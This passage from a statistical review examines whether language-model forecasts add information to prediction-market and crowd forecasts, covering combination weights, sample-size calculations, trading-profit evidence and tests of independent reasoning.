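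Showing the model the crowd's forecast can also destroy information. When Tiwari and colleagues did this, the average gap between model and outside forecast shrank from 12.6 to 7.2 percentage points and the models became more accurate, but their combination value halved. The models must have given up useful disagreements more readily than useless ones, because the best total weight on them fell from 0.13 to 0.06. If every forecast had moved the same fraction of the way towards the crowd's, the best weight would have risen to undo the move, and the combination could have kept its full value.

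It is therefore better to collect the model's forecast before showing it the crowd's, and to combine the two with a formula.

### Gains over traded prices

Alur and colleagues report the most encouraging result against a traded market. Their system did worse than the market price on the 1,610 questions, which came from 322 markets at five dates each, scoring 0.126 against the price's 0.111. But a combination with a weight of 0.33 on the system scored 0.106. This improved on the price by about 4%, or 0.005, twice the gain that Tiwari and colleagues found.

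The evidence is less precise than the count of 1,610 questions suggests, because all five forecasts for a market share one outcome. A resampling method should therefore draw whole markets, but Alur and colleagues describe 1,000 resamples without mentioning grouping by market. Their 95% confidence interval for the system's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47. If the five dates added no more information than one, the interval should be about 2.2 times as wide, with a lower end around zero or below. The correct width is probably somewhere in between, because a forecast made 90 days before the outcome differs a good deal from one made the day before.

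The published upper limit of the interval for the price's weight, 0.80, also seems to be a misprint. The two weights sum to one, so the interval should run from 0.53 to 0.88.

The researchers' choice of markets could also have helped the system. They included every suitable market that resolved within a seven-week period. A market with a later deadline could enter the sample only by resolving early, which usually means the event happened. Prices in such a sample may be too low on average, and a system that simply gave higher probabilities would appear to correct them. Recalibrating the price on earlier markets chosen in the same way would remove this advantage, but the researchers used the raw price.

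Leakage is another concern, because the tests of how much it affected the score used ForecastBench questions, not these markets. The gain may well be real, but it needs to be confirmed on live markets with a weight fixed in advance.

On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the regression gave the system's forecast a weight of 0.87, and the price added nothing useful. This is unsurprising because this version of the system had already been given the price.

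Kim and colleagues found a much smaller gain in mention markets. They gave the market price a weight of 0.7 and the model's updated forecast 0.3, which lowered the Brier score from the market's 0.1402 to 0.1392 on 856 markets. The market's score appears once in the text as 0.1441, but both tables that report it have 0.1402. The blend was on the right side of 50% in about four more markets than the price was. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the 856 markets come from only 70 earnings calls, so chance could easily explain a difference this small.

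For Polymarket, Tiwari and colleagues found a gain of only 0.0004 (95% confidence interval −0.0001 to 0.0009). The whole interval lies below 0.001, the smallest improvement they had decided in advance would matter in practice. With 1,904 questions, they can say with some confidence that these four models had almost nothing useful to add to Polymarket prices.

### Where the four weaker models helped

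The four models were two open-weight models from OpenAI and two Llama models from Meta, none of them close to the frontier in 2026. They had no search, and their training data ended at least 31 days before each forecast date. Their gain came almost entirely from sources other than Polymarket:

| Source | Questions | Recalibrated crowd | Combined | Gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
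| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.0004 (−0.0001 to 0.0009) |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 0.0037 (0.0024 to 0.0051) |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 0.0031 (0.0018 to 0.0044) |
| INFER, a forecasting platform | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 0.0048 (0.0028 to 0.0067) |

On the other 520 questions, which covered topics such as economic statistics and armed conflict, the outside forecast came from statistical models, so the gain on them is not evidence about human crowds. Without those questions, the average gain is 0.0023 instead of 0.0025.

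The contrast between Polymarket and Manifold suggests that play-money prices are easier to improve on, at least for these models. The sites also differ in their topics and in how many people trade, so play money may not be the reason.

To examine participation more directly, Tiwari and colleagues ranked each source's questions by trading activity or number of forecasters and divided them into quarters.

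| Participation | Average total weight on the models | Gain in a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
| Second quarter | 0.15 | 0.0013 |
| Third quarter | 0.08 | 0.0007 |
| Highest quarter | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

The fall in weight from 0.20 to 0.03 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method sets weights by source and updates them as questions resolve. Two Manifold questions from the same day therefore get the same weights, even if one has 10 traders and the other 1,000. Since questions are sorted into quarters within each source, the difference in weights between quarters must come from when people asked the questions. For example, the weights may have fallen over time while participation grew.

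The separate test is better evidence. For each participation quarter, the researchers fitted one weight on the average of the four models, using the earliest 80% of questions, and tested it on the rest. The gain fell steadily as participation rose and was indistinguishable from zero in the busiest quarter. This test used the raw crowd forecast, so part of the gain in quiet markets could come from correcting the crowd's poor calibration. Higher participation is still a natural explanation for the decline, because each new trader may bring information that a model would otherwise have added.

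The overall result also still needs confirmation, since the interval for the gain on the later questions ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049.

### Why another similar model adds little

If adding one model to the human forecast helps a little, adding several might help more. The blending formula extends to any number of forecasters: the squared error of their average forecast equals their average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Adding a model that agrees with the others leaves that variance small, so little is subtracted from the average error.

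Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, tested this on 113 Metaculus questions in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. They looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models, with at most three from any one model. The best of the 101 possible combinations had two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

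They then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Removing the specially trained model lowered it by 0.6, and removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it mattered most because its forecasts differed more from the others', while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could largely replace each other.

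These figures are uncertain because the researchers chose and scored the teams on the same questions and reported no confidence intervals. With 113 questions, one unnecessary weight can appear to improve the score by as much as about 0.6 points by chance. Grok 4's contribution is well above that, but the specially trained model's isn't.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors and calculates that three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. The standard formula gives 1.2. Both figures probably understate the benefit of adding a second model, because unexpected outcomes affect all the models' errors and so raise the correlation. But the models clearly still share many mistakes.

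Search can make models even more alike. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four agents chose the same favourite in 92% of 104 matches. Each agent's probabilities correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99, so the average of all four would be very close to the market price.

Averaging repeated runs of one model helps in a more limited way, because it reduces random variation between runs but not errors the model makes every time. Averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score of Alur and colleagues' system from 0.1182 to 0.1140, and most of the improvement came from the first five.

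A survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describes two ways to make models benefit more from each other's forecasts. In one study, discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. In another, giving agents different evidence made them less likely to follow one another.

Models that differ from each other may still add little to the crowd's forecast. When Tiwari and colleagues pooled their four models without the outside forecast, the pool scored 0.0873, about 8% better than the best single model but 15% worse than the outside forecast. Much of the benefit of pooling came from cancelling the models' errors, which a user with a good crowd forecast can mostly avoid by giving the models a small weight. A researcher choosing a second model for such a user should measure how much it improves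 a forecast that already combines the crowd and the first model.

### How far the findings can be reconciled

The positive and null results fit the same formula. A less accurate model is useful if its disagreement with the crowd is large enough to make up for its lower accuracy. We can work out both quantities from the published scores and weights:

| Combination | Model's Brier score minus the crowd's | Mean squared difference between forecasts | Best weight on the model |
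|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, 322 markets | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.33 |
| Kim and colleagues, mention markets | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.27 |
| ForecastGym, average of four models | 0.043 | 0.034 | No positive weight |

On ForecastGym, the models were too inaccurate, given how much they disagreed with the market price, for a blend to help. Alur and colleagues' system typically differed from the market by 21 points, but its Brier score was worse than the market's by only a third of the mean squared difference between their forecasts, so a blend could help. Kim and colleagues' model was given the price and its forecasts were closer to it, so a blend had less to gain even with a similar weight on the model.

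Participation explains much of the variation within the study by Tiwari and colleagues, but it doesn't explain why Alur and colleagues found a larger gain in a traded market than the first study found on Polymarket. However, the markets Alur and colleagues used may not all have been busy. They required only 5,000 contracts over a market's lifetime, and a market at that minimum would pay out at most $5,000 if each contract pays $1. Results by trading volume would show whether the gain came from the markets with less trading.

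Search is the most obvious other difference. In Alur and colleagues' live test, their system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, worse than always answering 50%. A model without recent news has much less information than any active market. It may still correct a general bias among traders, but it can't notice that they have overlooked yesterday's court filing. Search alone isn't enough, because the model may find only what the traders already know.

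The benefit of combining model and human forecasts depends mainly on how accurate the model is relative to the people. In the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had models and people rank 30 live Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, and the best of three trained investors reached 0.45. Combining the two with equal weight gave 0.67, worse than the model alone.

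This null result concerns what a person adds to a stronger model, whereas the usual question is what a model adds to human forecasts. Someone who had only the investor's ranking would have gained a lot from the model. If the combined ranking behaves like a simple average, the three correlations imply that even the best weights would have left the result at about 0.74, so equal weighting doesn't fully explain the lack of improvement. The investor's ranking seems to have contained almost no useful information that the model's lacked, although 30 projects are too few to be sure, and a result for one investor may not hold for a market.

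A stronger model doesn't necessarily add more information to a good crowd's forecast. On ForecastBench, newer models without their own research added no more information to the market price than older ones did. A more accurate model brings less error to the combined forecast, but its forecasts may also be closer to the crowd's, which reduces the benefit of combining them.

Participation is therefore the explanation with the best direct support. The evidence for search comes from comparing studies that also used different models, questions and dates. A researcher could separate the effects of participation, search and model by running an older and a newer model on the same live markets, with and without search, and reporting the gain over the recalibrated price at several levels of trading volume. If search supplies the missing information, the newer model's gain in busy markets should largely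 disappear when it can't search.

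## Examining the questions on which model and crowd disagree

A model can improve the crowd's forecast only on questions where the two differ, and a few large gaps usually decide the result. The denominator of the formula for combination value sums the squared gaps, so one 20-point gap adds as much to it as a hundred 2-point gaps. It is therefore worth sorting these questions, counting how they turned out and reading the model's reasoning on each.

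### Setting up the comparison

Before anyone knows the outcomes, the researcher should decide how large a gap between the model's and the crowd's forecasts counts as a disagreement. Ten or fifteen percentage points is a reasonable minimum, as long as it exceeds the market's bid-ask spread.

The researcher next sorts the questions by the size and direction of the gap between the two forecasts. Direction matters because a crowd may overrate dramatic events in general. If so, a model that is merely sceptical will look good when its forecast is below the crowd's but not when it is above. Within each group, the researcher compares how often the events happened with the average forecasts of the crowd and the model.

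Suppose the crowd's forecasts average 70% and the model's average 55%. If about 70% of the events happen, the result favours the crowd, and if about 55% happen, it favours the model. If 65% happen, the result is a third of the way from the crowd's average to the model's. That corresponds to a weight of one third on the model, which is about what Alur and colleagues estimated for their system relative to market prices. If more than 70% happen, the model differed from the crowd in the wrong direction.

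Each event should count once. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, collected 72,136 markets for the Prophet Arena benchmark, but these came from only 1,367 events, because one event can have dozens of contracts, such as one for each team that might win a championship. Repeated forecasts of the same question also count one event more than once. A simple rule is to use the first date on which the gap exceeds the minimum and average over the event's contracts.

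### How many disagreements a test needs

To tell a true frequency of 55% from one of 70%, a researcher needs about 62 independent questions. This assumes a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting that the model is right:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.70 × 0.30) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.15]² = 61.1

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.842 from the 80%. The first square root is the standard deviation of a single outcome if the crowd is right, and the second is the standard deviation if the model is right. The 0.15 is the gap between the two forecasts. With 62 questions, the crowd's forecast implies about 43 events and the model's about 34. The researcher rejects the crowd's forecast if 37 or fewer happen.

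This is the easy case, because it assumes that the model is entirely right. If the truth is closer to the crowd's forecast, the test needs many more questions.

| True frequency | Distance from the crowd's 70% to the model's 55% | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | All the way | 62 |
| 62.5% | Half | 240 |
| 65% | A third | 534 |

A 2026 ForecastBench round has about 40 to 100 resolved market questions, so it may include only a handful of suitable cases. The number depends on whether the model sees the market price. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) reports gap sizes for models on Prophet Arena, which includes market prices in its prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the price by more than 15 points on about 11% of its bets, and Gemini 3 on about 6%. At 11%, a round would yield 4 to 11 such gaps, counting all price levels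 and both directions, so collecting 62 would take roughly six to fourteen rounds.

Models that aren't given the market price disagree with it far more often. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets without the price, at five points in each market's life. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the price by more than 20 points in 303 of its 750 forecasts.

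### Why large gaps are often mistakes

Selecting the questions with the largest gaps also selects for large errors by both forecasters, but mostly by the less accurate one. Suppose the crowd's forecasts typically miss the true probability by 5 points and the model's by 15, and that these errors are independent. The variance of the gap is then 5² + 15² = 250, and the model's errors contribute 225 of that, or 90%. When the two forecasts differ by 20 points, the model's error therefore accounts for 18 of those points on average and the crowd's for 2.

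The share of disagreements in which the outcome falls on the model's side of the market price can be misleading. Lee and colleagues report this share for questions where Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points. The outcome fell on Claude's side in 80.9% of the 68 cases where the price was between 40% and 60%, but in only 19.8% of the 81 cases where the price was within ten points of 0% or 100%.

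The second figure is better than it looks, because Claude was favouring outcomes that the market considered unlikely. When the price is above 90% or below 10%, a forecast that differs from it by 20 points must give the unlikely outcome a higher probability than the market does. If the prices had been accurate, that outcome would have occurred less than 10% of the time, but it occurred about twice as often. Claude's disagreements were therefore in a useful direction but much too large, and its Brier score on these cases was 72% worse than the market's. Moving the price slightly towards Claude's forecast would probably have made it more accurate.

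The samples are small, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Each market can appear five times, so in the worst case the 81 forecasts provide only as much evidence as 16 markets. Chance could then easily explain the excess of about ten points over the price, but the 80.9% would still be more than two standard errors above the roughly 50% that the prices implied.

Gu and colleagues also found that when a model's forecast for one side was 50 to 70 points above the price, that side won between 16% and 34% of the time, depending on the group of models. Because such a side costs at most 50 cents, these bets can profit overall even if most of them lose, and simulated returns ranged from −17% to +26%. At gaps of 90 points or more, returns ranged from −58% to +192%. Gaps that large made up 1% to 4% of bets, so a few lucky results could account for the gains.

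Choosing a category of questions after seeing the outcomes can make a model look more skilled than it is, just as picking the best of many models can. Splitting the questions by five topics, two directions of disagreement and three gap sizes gives 30 groups, and at least one will probably pass a test at the 5% level by luck.

Results by topic can vary widely even between versions of one model. Li and colleagues found that, among topics with at least 20 questions, geopolitics was the best for Claude Opus 4.1, with a Brier score of 0.102, and the worst for Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.229, although both models answered the same 34 questions. A researcher who had tested only the older model might have concluded that it was especially good at geopolitics.

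A promising group should therefore count as a hypothesis to test on new questions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets* (Halldórsson, 2026), for example, a regression that combined several models with Polymarket prices was about as accurate as the prices alone in some cases, but it failed to generalise under more realistic tests.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

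To learn why the forecasts differed, someone has to read the model's reasoning, its sources, the question's rules and the trading record. Most disagreements will have one of the following causes.

| Likely cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The model had fresher news | A source that is newer than the last trades |
| Model and crowd read the rules differently | Reasoning that turns on a date, a definition or a data source |
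| The model relied on a base rate | Reasoning about how often such events happen, with little current news |
| The price was stale or thinly traded | A wide spread, few recent trades, or related contracts with inconsistent prices |
| The model hedged | A forecast between the crowd's and 50%, with no evidence to explain the difference |
| Plain error | A wrong fact, a misread question, or Yes and No swapped |

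Readers should label the cause of each disagreement before they know the outcome. Otherwise, they will tend to call the same argument an insight if the model was right and an error if it was wrong. Ideally, two people label each case independently. They also need an "unclear" label, partly because the model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced its forecast.

Gu and colleagues describe several disagreements, including one over whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would hold more than 415 million barrels on 1 April 2026. The reserve had held 415.44 million for weeks, but the government had announced a large release, so the price of a Yes contract fell to 12 cents. Gemini 3's forecast matched the market's at first. On 30 March, the model took into account that the official report gives the reserve's level as of 7 a.m. on Fridays, and that the government had awarded the first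 contracts for the release only on the preceding Friday. It predicted that the next report would still show the old level, and the following day's report did. The model had no secret information about oil, but it seems to have applied the measurement rules more carefully than the traders did.

Another question was whether the president would sign an executive order between 19 and 25 April. Gemini 3 gave eight forecasts near the market's 77%, then dropped to 31% after finding that the order in the news dated from 18 April, one day too early to count. The president signed none that week. The model's explanation, that traders had confused the dates, is plausible but unverified.

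In a third case, the disagreement was smaller than reported. After the Atlanta Falcons decided to release the quarterback Kirk Cousins, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 3% chance that he would stay with the team or retire. Gu and colleagues list the market's price as 78% and attribute the 75-point gap to the model's use of same-day news. But 78 cents was the price to buy Yes, and No cost 83 cents. Offering to sell No at 83 cents is equivalent to offering to buy Yes at 17 cents, so the market's quotes ran from 17% to 78%. Claude was only 14 points below the lower quote. The 75-point gap probably arose mainly because the market had hardly any active traders, and a researcher who used 78% as the crowd forecast would have given the model far too much credit.

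Some disagreements arise because the model and the crowd interpret the question differently. Gu and colleagues excluded a contract on which AI model would be "top-ranked" at the end of April 2026 because the rules didn't say which ranking would count. A model and a crowd could agree about every leaderboard and still give very different forecasts on such a question.

In all three cases with known outcomes, the model's forecast was closer than the crowd's, so these cases illustrate possible causes but don't show how common each cause is. A researcher would have to classify every gap above the minimum to find that out, including those where the crowd's forecast was closer.

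### Where the crowd is unsure

The idea that models do best when the crowd is uncertain comes from an early forecasting system. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had language models search for news and averaged their forecasts on questions from five markets and forecasting platforms. The system's Brier score was 0.179, clearly worse than the crowd's 0.149. But when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system did slightly better than the crowd. The researchers first noticed this pattern on one set of questions and then checked it on another, which makes it more credible than if they had chosen the range after seeing all the results.

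The system's tendency to hedge partly explains this pattern, because hedging worsens a score only slightly when the crowd is itself near 50%. Suppose a calibrated crowd's forecasts are spread evenly between 30% and 70%. Someone who always answers 50% scores only 0.013 worse than the crowd. If the forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, the same person scores 0.203 worse. Any cautious forecaster will therefore compare better with the crowd on questions where the crowd is uncertain, though hedging can't explain beating the crowd on those questions.

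Later models have beaten the market price by more than they could have by hedging toward 50%. In the forecasts that Lee and colleagues collected with web search, seven of ten models had better Brier scores than the market when the price was between 40% and 60%. Claude Opus 4.5's score was 30% better than the market's. Always answering 50% in that price range would have scored about 1% worse than a calibrated market. All ten models did much worse than the market when the price was within ten points of 0% or 100%.

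Timing mattered too. Four of the ten models beat the price just after the markets opened, but none did just before the markets closed. Yang and colleagues similarly found that several leading models were ahead of the market long before an event resolved and behind it in the final hours. Traders react quickly to late news, while an early price may come from a few people. Half of Lee and colleagues' markets attracted less than about $35,000 of trading in total.

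Not all the evidence agrees. Halldórsson compared models with Polymarket and found the market price more accurate at every stage of a market's life and every level of liquidity. Lee and colleagues relied on date-filtered searches, which can leak later information, although Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting forecasts before the events resolved. Young markets also tend to be uncertain and thinly traded, so we can't tell from these studies whether youth, uncertainty or thin trading helps a model add information to the crowd's forecast. A live test that recorded each market's age, uncertainty and liquidity would be more useful than another average over all questions.

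### Trading profit as evidence

Profit seems like a natural test of added information, because a trader with nothing to add to the price shouldn't expect to make money. A model can be profitable without being more accurate than the price. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the price is 50%, the model's forecast is 90% and the true chance is 60%. The forecast is further from the true chance than the price is, but a trader who follows it pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60 cents on average.

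Their general result shows what profit measures. Suppose a trader buys 2(f − g) contracts at the price g, where f is the model's forecast, and bets on No when that number is negative. If y is the outcome, the profit before costs is

2(f − g)(y − g) = [(g − y)² − (f − y)²] + (f − g)²

The part in square brackets is the model's advantage over the price in Brier score, and the last term is the squared gap. The average profit over many questions is positive exactly when giving the model a small weight would improve the price's Brier score. Profit under this rule is therefore evidence of combination value, even if the model has no replacement advantage. Like combination value, this profit can also come from correcting the price's poor calibration.

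The same forecasts can make or lose money depending on the betting rule. In simulated trades on past markets, bets based on Claude Fable 5's forecasts returned 29% when they were proportional to the gap between the forecast and the market price. Betting only on the largest gap in each event lost about 19%. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) also found, in a modest sample, that changing which bets were placed and how large they were improved results without changing the forecasts.

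Trading costs can hide useful information in a model's forecast. If buyers pay 40 cents for a contract and sellers receive 34, a model that correctly moves the forecast from 37% to 39% has improved it, but nobody can profit by trading on the improvement. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed past Kalshi markets and found that frequent trading can lose money through transaction costs as well as wrong bets.

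Several studies have recorded the trading results of language models. Yang and colleagues simulated a $1 bet on every market in their data. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) simulated trades against Polymarket's recorded offers. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. Gu and colleagues also ran a small live trial on Kalshi with Gemini 3.

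| Study | Money | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Simulated | Events resolved before 11 October 2025 | GPT-5, the top-ranked model, got back $0.94 per $1 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Simulated | One week of forecasts, February 2026 | Two of seven models made a profit (17.6% and 6.2%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Real, $10,000 per model | 57 days, January to March 2026 | All six models lost between 16% and 31% |
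| Gu and colleagues | Real, $200 | 26 days, April and May 2026 | A profit of 80% |

GPT-5's loss is weak evidence that its forecasts added no information to the market's. The simulated trader bet on every market, even where the forecast barely differed from the price. Betting by the same rule with the market's own probabilities returned only about $0.90 per $1, so most of GPT-5's loss probably came from the cost of betting. The difference between GPT-5's $0.94 and the market's $0.90 is within the margin of error.

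The two profits that Cheng and colleagues report could easily be luck. For each profitable model, the average return per trade was 0.01 or 0.02 times the standard deviation of the returns. With at most about 5,100 trades per model, that is less than two standard errors above zero, even if the trades were independent. A few successful bets on unlikely events returned more than 1,000% each. The profits also shrank as the basic stake rose from $10 to $1,000, because larger orders used up the best offers and were filled partly at worse prices.

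The losses in the study by Zhang and colleagues deserve more weight, since they involved real money and the researchers published every model's result. The models couldn't make money trading on their own on Kalshi, but their forecasts could still have added information to the price. Each model made between 129 and 886 trades, in markets where the spread was often 2 to 5 cents, and chose its own stakes, so trading costs and poor stakes could have contributed to the losses. All six also traded the same kinds of contract in the same weeks, so their losses aren't independent. On Polymarket they lost only about 1% on average in a month, but they traded less there, and one made no trades.

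The live trial with Gemini 3 is encouraging but very small. The account grew from $200 to $360.67 after $26.31 in fees. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain falls from 80% to 24%, and about $65 of the $161 profit came from the petroleum and executive-order contracts. Only 236 of the 396 orders went through, even at this size, so the result is weak evidence of what a larger account could earn. One of the researchers works for Kalshi, which benefits if people believe such trading is profitable, although the trial's trading history is public.

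The largest claims are the least documented. In July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that the founder of Preseen said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder of FutureSearch said the company was beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The article's author believes both claims, but the article includes no trading records for either.

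If the Preseen figure is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation. When every price is fair, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, and fees make the chance smaller. One of Kalshi's many customers might still have done it by luck, but that person would be unlikely to also run a strong forecasting system. Preseen's results in public tournaments are uneven but support its claim to have one. Its bot beat every human in a finance tournament on Metaculus, but its entry in the summer Metaculus Cup had fallen to about 40th by July.

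Even if a profit on that scale was real, it may not have come from better forecasts of events. A fast program can also make money by trading related contracts whose prices are inconsistent, or by reacting to news a few minutes before other traders. The founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest. This suggests the profit came from prices other traders had neglected, and it doesn't show that the system could improve on the price in a busy market.

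People whose bots lost money have little reason to talk about it at a conference, so readers hear about the winners without knowing how many others tried. Studies that report every model they tested are therefore more informative than the founders' much larger figures. Preseen could remove most of the doubt by publishing the account's full history, including deposits and fees, and the results of any other accounts it ran.

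## Telling an independent model of the world from an echo

How a model arrives at its forecasts matters little to someone who only wants a better number than the market price, but it matters when they ask about something no market covers. Alexander hopes that AI forecasters will answer questions about the effects of policies, which prediction markets handle badly, but says we still need to learn how far their success carries over. A model that works out its own estimates may keep much of its accuracy on such questions, while one that echoes people's expectations will have fewer expectations to repeat.

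### Why a gain doesn't prove independent reasoning

If a model's forecast helps predict outcomes even after accounting for the market price, the model may have reasoned well about the events, or it may just have had access to more recent news than the traders. If the news explains its advantage, that advantage should disappear against a crowd forecast taken slightly later.

The model may instead be correcting a bias that the crowd has on a whole class of questions. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that, among markets with a final price between 20% and 80%, those about their creators' own goals overstated the chance of "Yes" by 8.2 points more than those about other events. A model could beat such prices by subtracting eight points on every question about a personal goal, without any information about the person. Similarly, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that political prices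 on Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%. A single correction for all questions can't remove biases that differ by topic, so a researcher with enough data should let the correction vary by topic.

Prices also contain noise, and almost any sensible second estimate helps average it out. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) counted 44,976 price moves of at least five points that came with heavy one-sided trading. Many of these moves probably reflect real news, but if some fade within days, a model that roughly reproduces last week's price will beat today's price on those markets. A researcher can test for this by adding the past week's average price to the encompassing regression. If the model's coefficient then falls to about zero, averaging out noise explains the model's gain.

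The hardest possibility to rule out is that the model is repeating what people better informed than the crowd say. Gu and colleagues describe a model forecasting a set of contracts on January rainfall in Dallas. It rejected a market price that implied near certainty because outside weather forecasts contradicted it. The model also detected that the market priced more than three inches of rain as more likely than more than two, which is logically impossible. Detecting that inconsistency took some reasoning, but the weather forecasts came from other people.

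An AI that repeats meteorologists' forecasts would probably add less to the crowd's forecast in a busier market. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, compared Kalshi prices with public forecasts for seven American cities. After an hour of trading, the market's typical error was about 10% lower than the best single public forecast's, and 3% lower than that of a weighted combination of six.

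Researchers can test for this kind of echo by adding bookmakers' odds, analysts' estimates or official projections to the regression as further crowd forecasts. They will never have every such forecast, so if the AI's forecast still adds information, that is evidence of independent reasoning but not proof.

### Why a null result doesn't prove copying

Two good forecasters with the same evidence should agree, so a model can reason independently and still add no information beyond the market price. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) sets out a theory in which calibrated forecasters differ only because they use different information.

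The crowd may also have all of the model's information and more. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) considers a forecaster whose information includes everyone else's. A weighted average should then put all its weight on that forecaster, however carefully the others reasoned.

Public weather forecasts could add nothing to a market's price even though they don't depend on it. Kalshi's traders can read the forecasts before betting, so if the price made full use of them, it would already include their information. But the forecasts come from measurements and simulations of the atmosphere, and they would be the same if nobody bet on the weather. A language model that doesn't copy the crowd can also produce a null result if the crowd has already used the same information.

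The model may also have reasoned independently and badly, or the test may have had too few questions to detect a small contribution.

### The agreement test

Questions where the model and the crowd agree can help show how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose both forecast 70%. If the model copied the crowd, its forecast gives no further reason to expect the event, and about 70% of such events should happen. If it reached 70% from separate evidence, more than 70% should happen.

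Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If both saw the same flip, 2/3 is still the best combined forecast. If they saw separate flips, the best combined forecast is 4/5. The forecasters report 2/3 in either case, so a researcher can't tell from the forecasts alone how much evidence they share, and needs the outcomes of many similar questions to find out.

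For two forecasts of 70%, the calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3. From a starting point of 50%, or even odds, each body of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give

7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9

which is a probability of 49/58, or about 84%. If one forecast echoes the other, there is only one body of evidence, and the answer stays at 70%.

Partly shared evidence usually gives a value in between. Multiplying the odds counts the shared part twice, so we divide by the odds that it would justify alone:

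combined odds = model's odds × crowd's odds / odds from the shared evidence

| Probability from the shared evidence alone | Best combined forecast when both say 70% |
|---|---|
| 50% (nothing shared) | 84% |
| 55% | 82% |
| 60% | 78% |
| 65% | 75% |
| 70% (everything shared) | 70% |

The best combined forecast can also be below 70%. If the shared evidence alone justifies 80%, and separate evidence lowers the model's forecast and the crowd's forecast to 70% each, combining them correctly gives 58%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) likewise shows that shared information can make the best combination less extreme than the average forecast.

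The 84% figure depends on the base rate. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. Two 40% forecasts of rain based on independent evidence would together justify 80%, because each is well above 10%. If 70% of similar events happen, however, two forecasters with no evidence about this particular event would both answer 70%, and the events would happen 70% of the time even though neither forecaster copied the other. The researcher should therefore choose questions with a base rate near 50%, or divide the combined odds by the base-rate odds.

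The calculation also assumes that the two bodies of evidence are independent once we know the outcome. In an example from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After seeing one head, a forecaster should give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Two separate heads justify 3/4, but multiplying the odds would give 4/5. The assumption fails here because both flips are evidence about the coin, and even perfect knowledge of the coin wouldn't settle the next flip.

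Each forecast must also be calibrated on its own. If prices in political markets are too close to 50%, events priced at 70% will happen more than 70% of the time, even if the model only copies the crowd's prices. The fair comparison is therefore with all events the crowd put at 70%, whatever the model forecast.

Telling a rate of 84% from one of 70% takes about 54 independent questions, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the shared evidence alone justifies a forecast of 60%, the expected rate is 78%, and telling that from 70% takes about 172 questions.

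The agreement test uses the same information as the encompassing regression, in which independent evidence would give both forecasts a coefficient of 1. For example, if the crowd's forecast is 70% and the model's is 30%, independent evidence of equal strength cancels out and half of the events should happen. The agreement test is easier to explain, but because the two tests use the same information, passing both doesn't count as two separate pieces of evidence. A rate of 84% shows only that the model's evidence was separate from the crowd's, and the model could have got that evidence from a bookmaker.

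### Taking human forecasts away

A more direct approach is to collect the model's forecast before a market opens, when there is no crowd forecast to copy, and compare it with the market price a few days later. The opening price is a poor comparison because, on Manifold, the market's creator chooses it.

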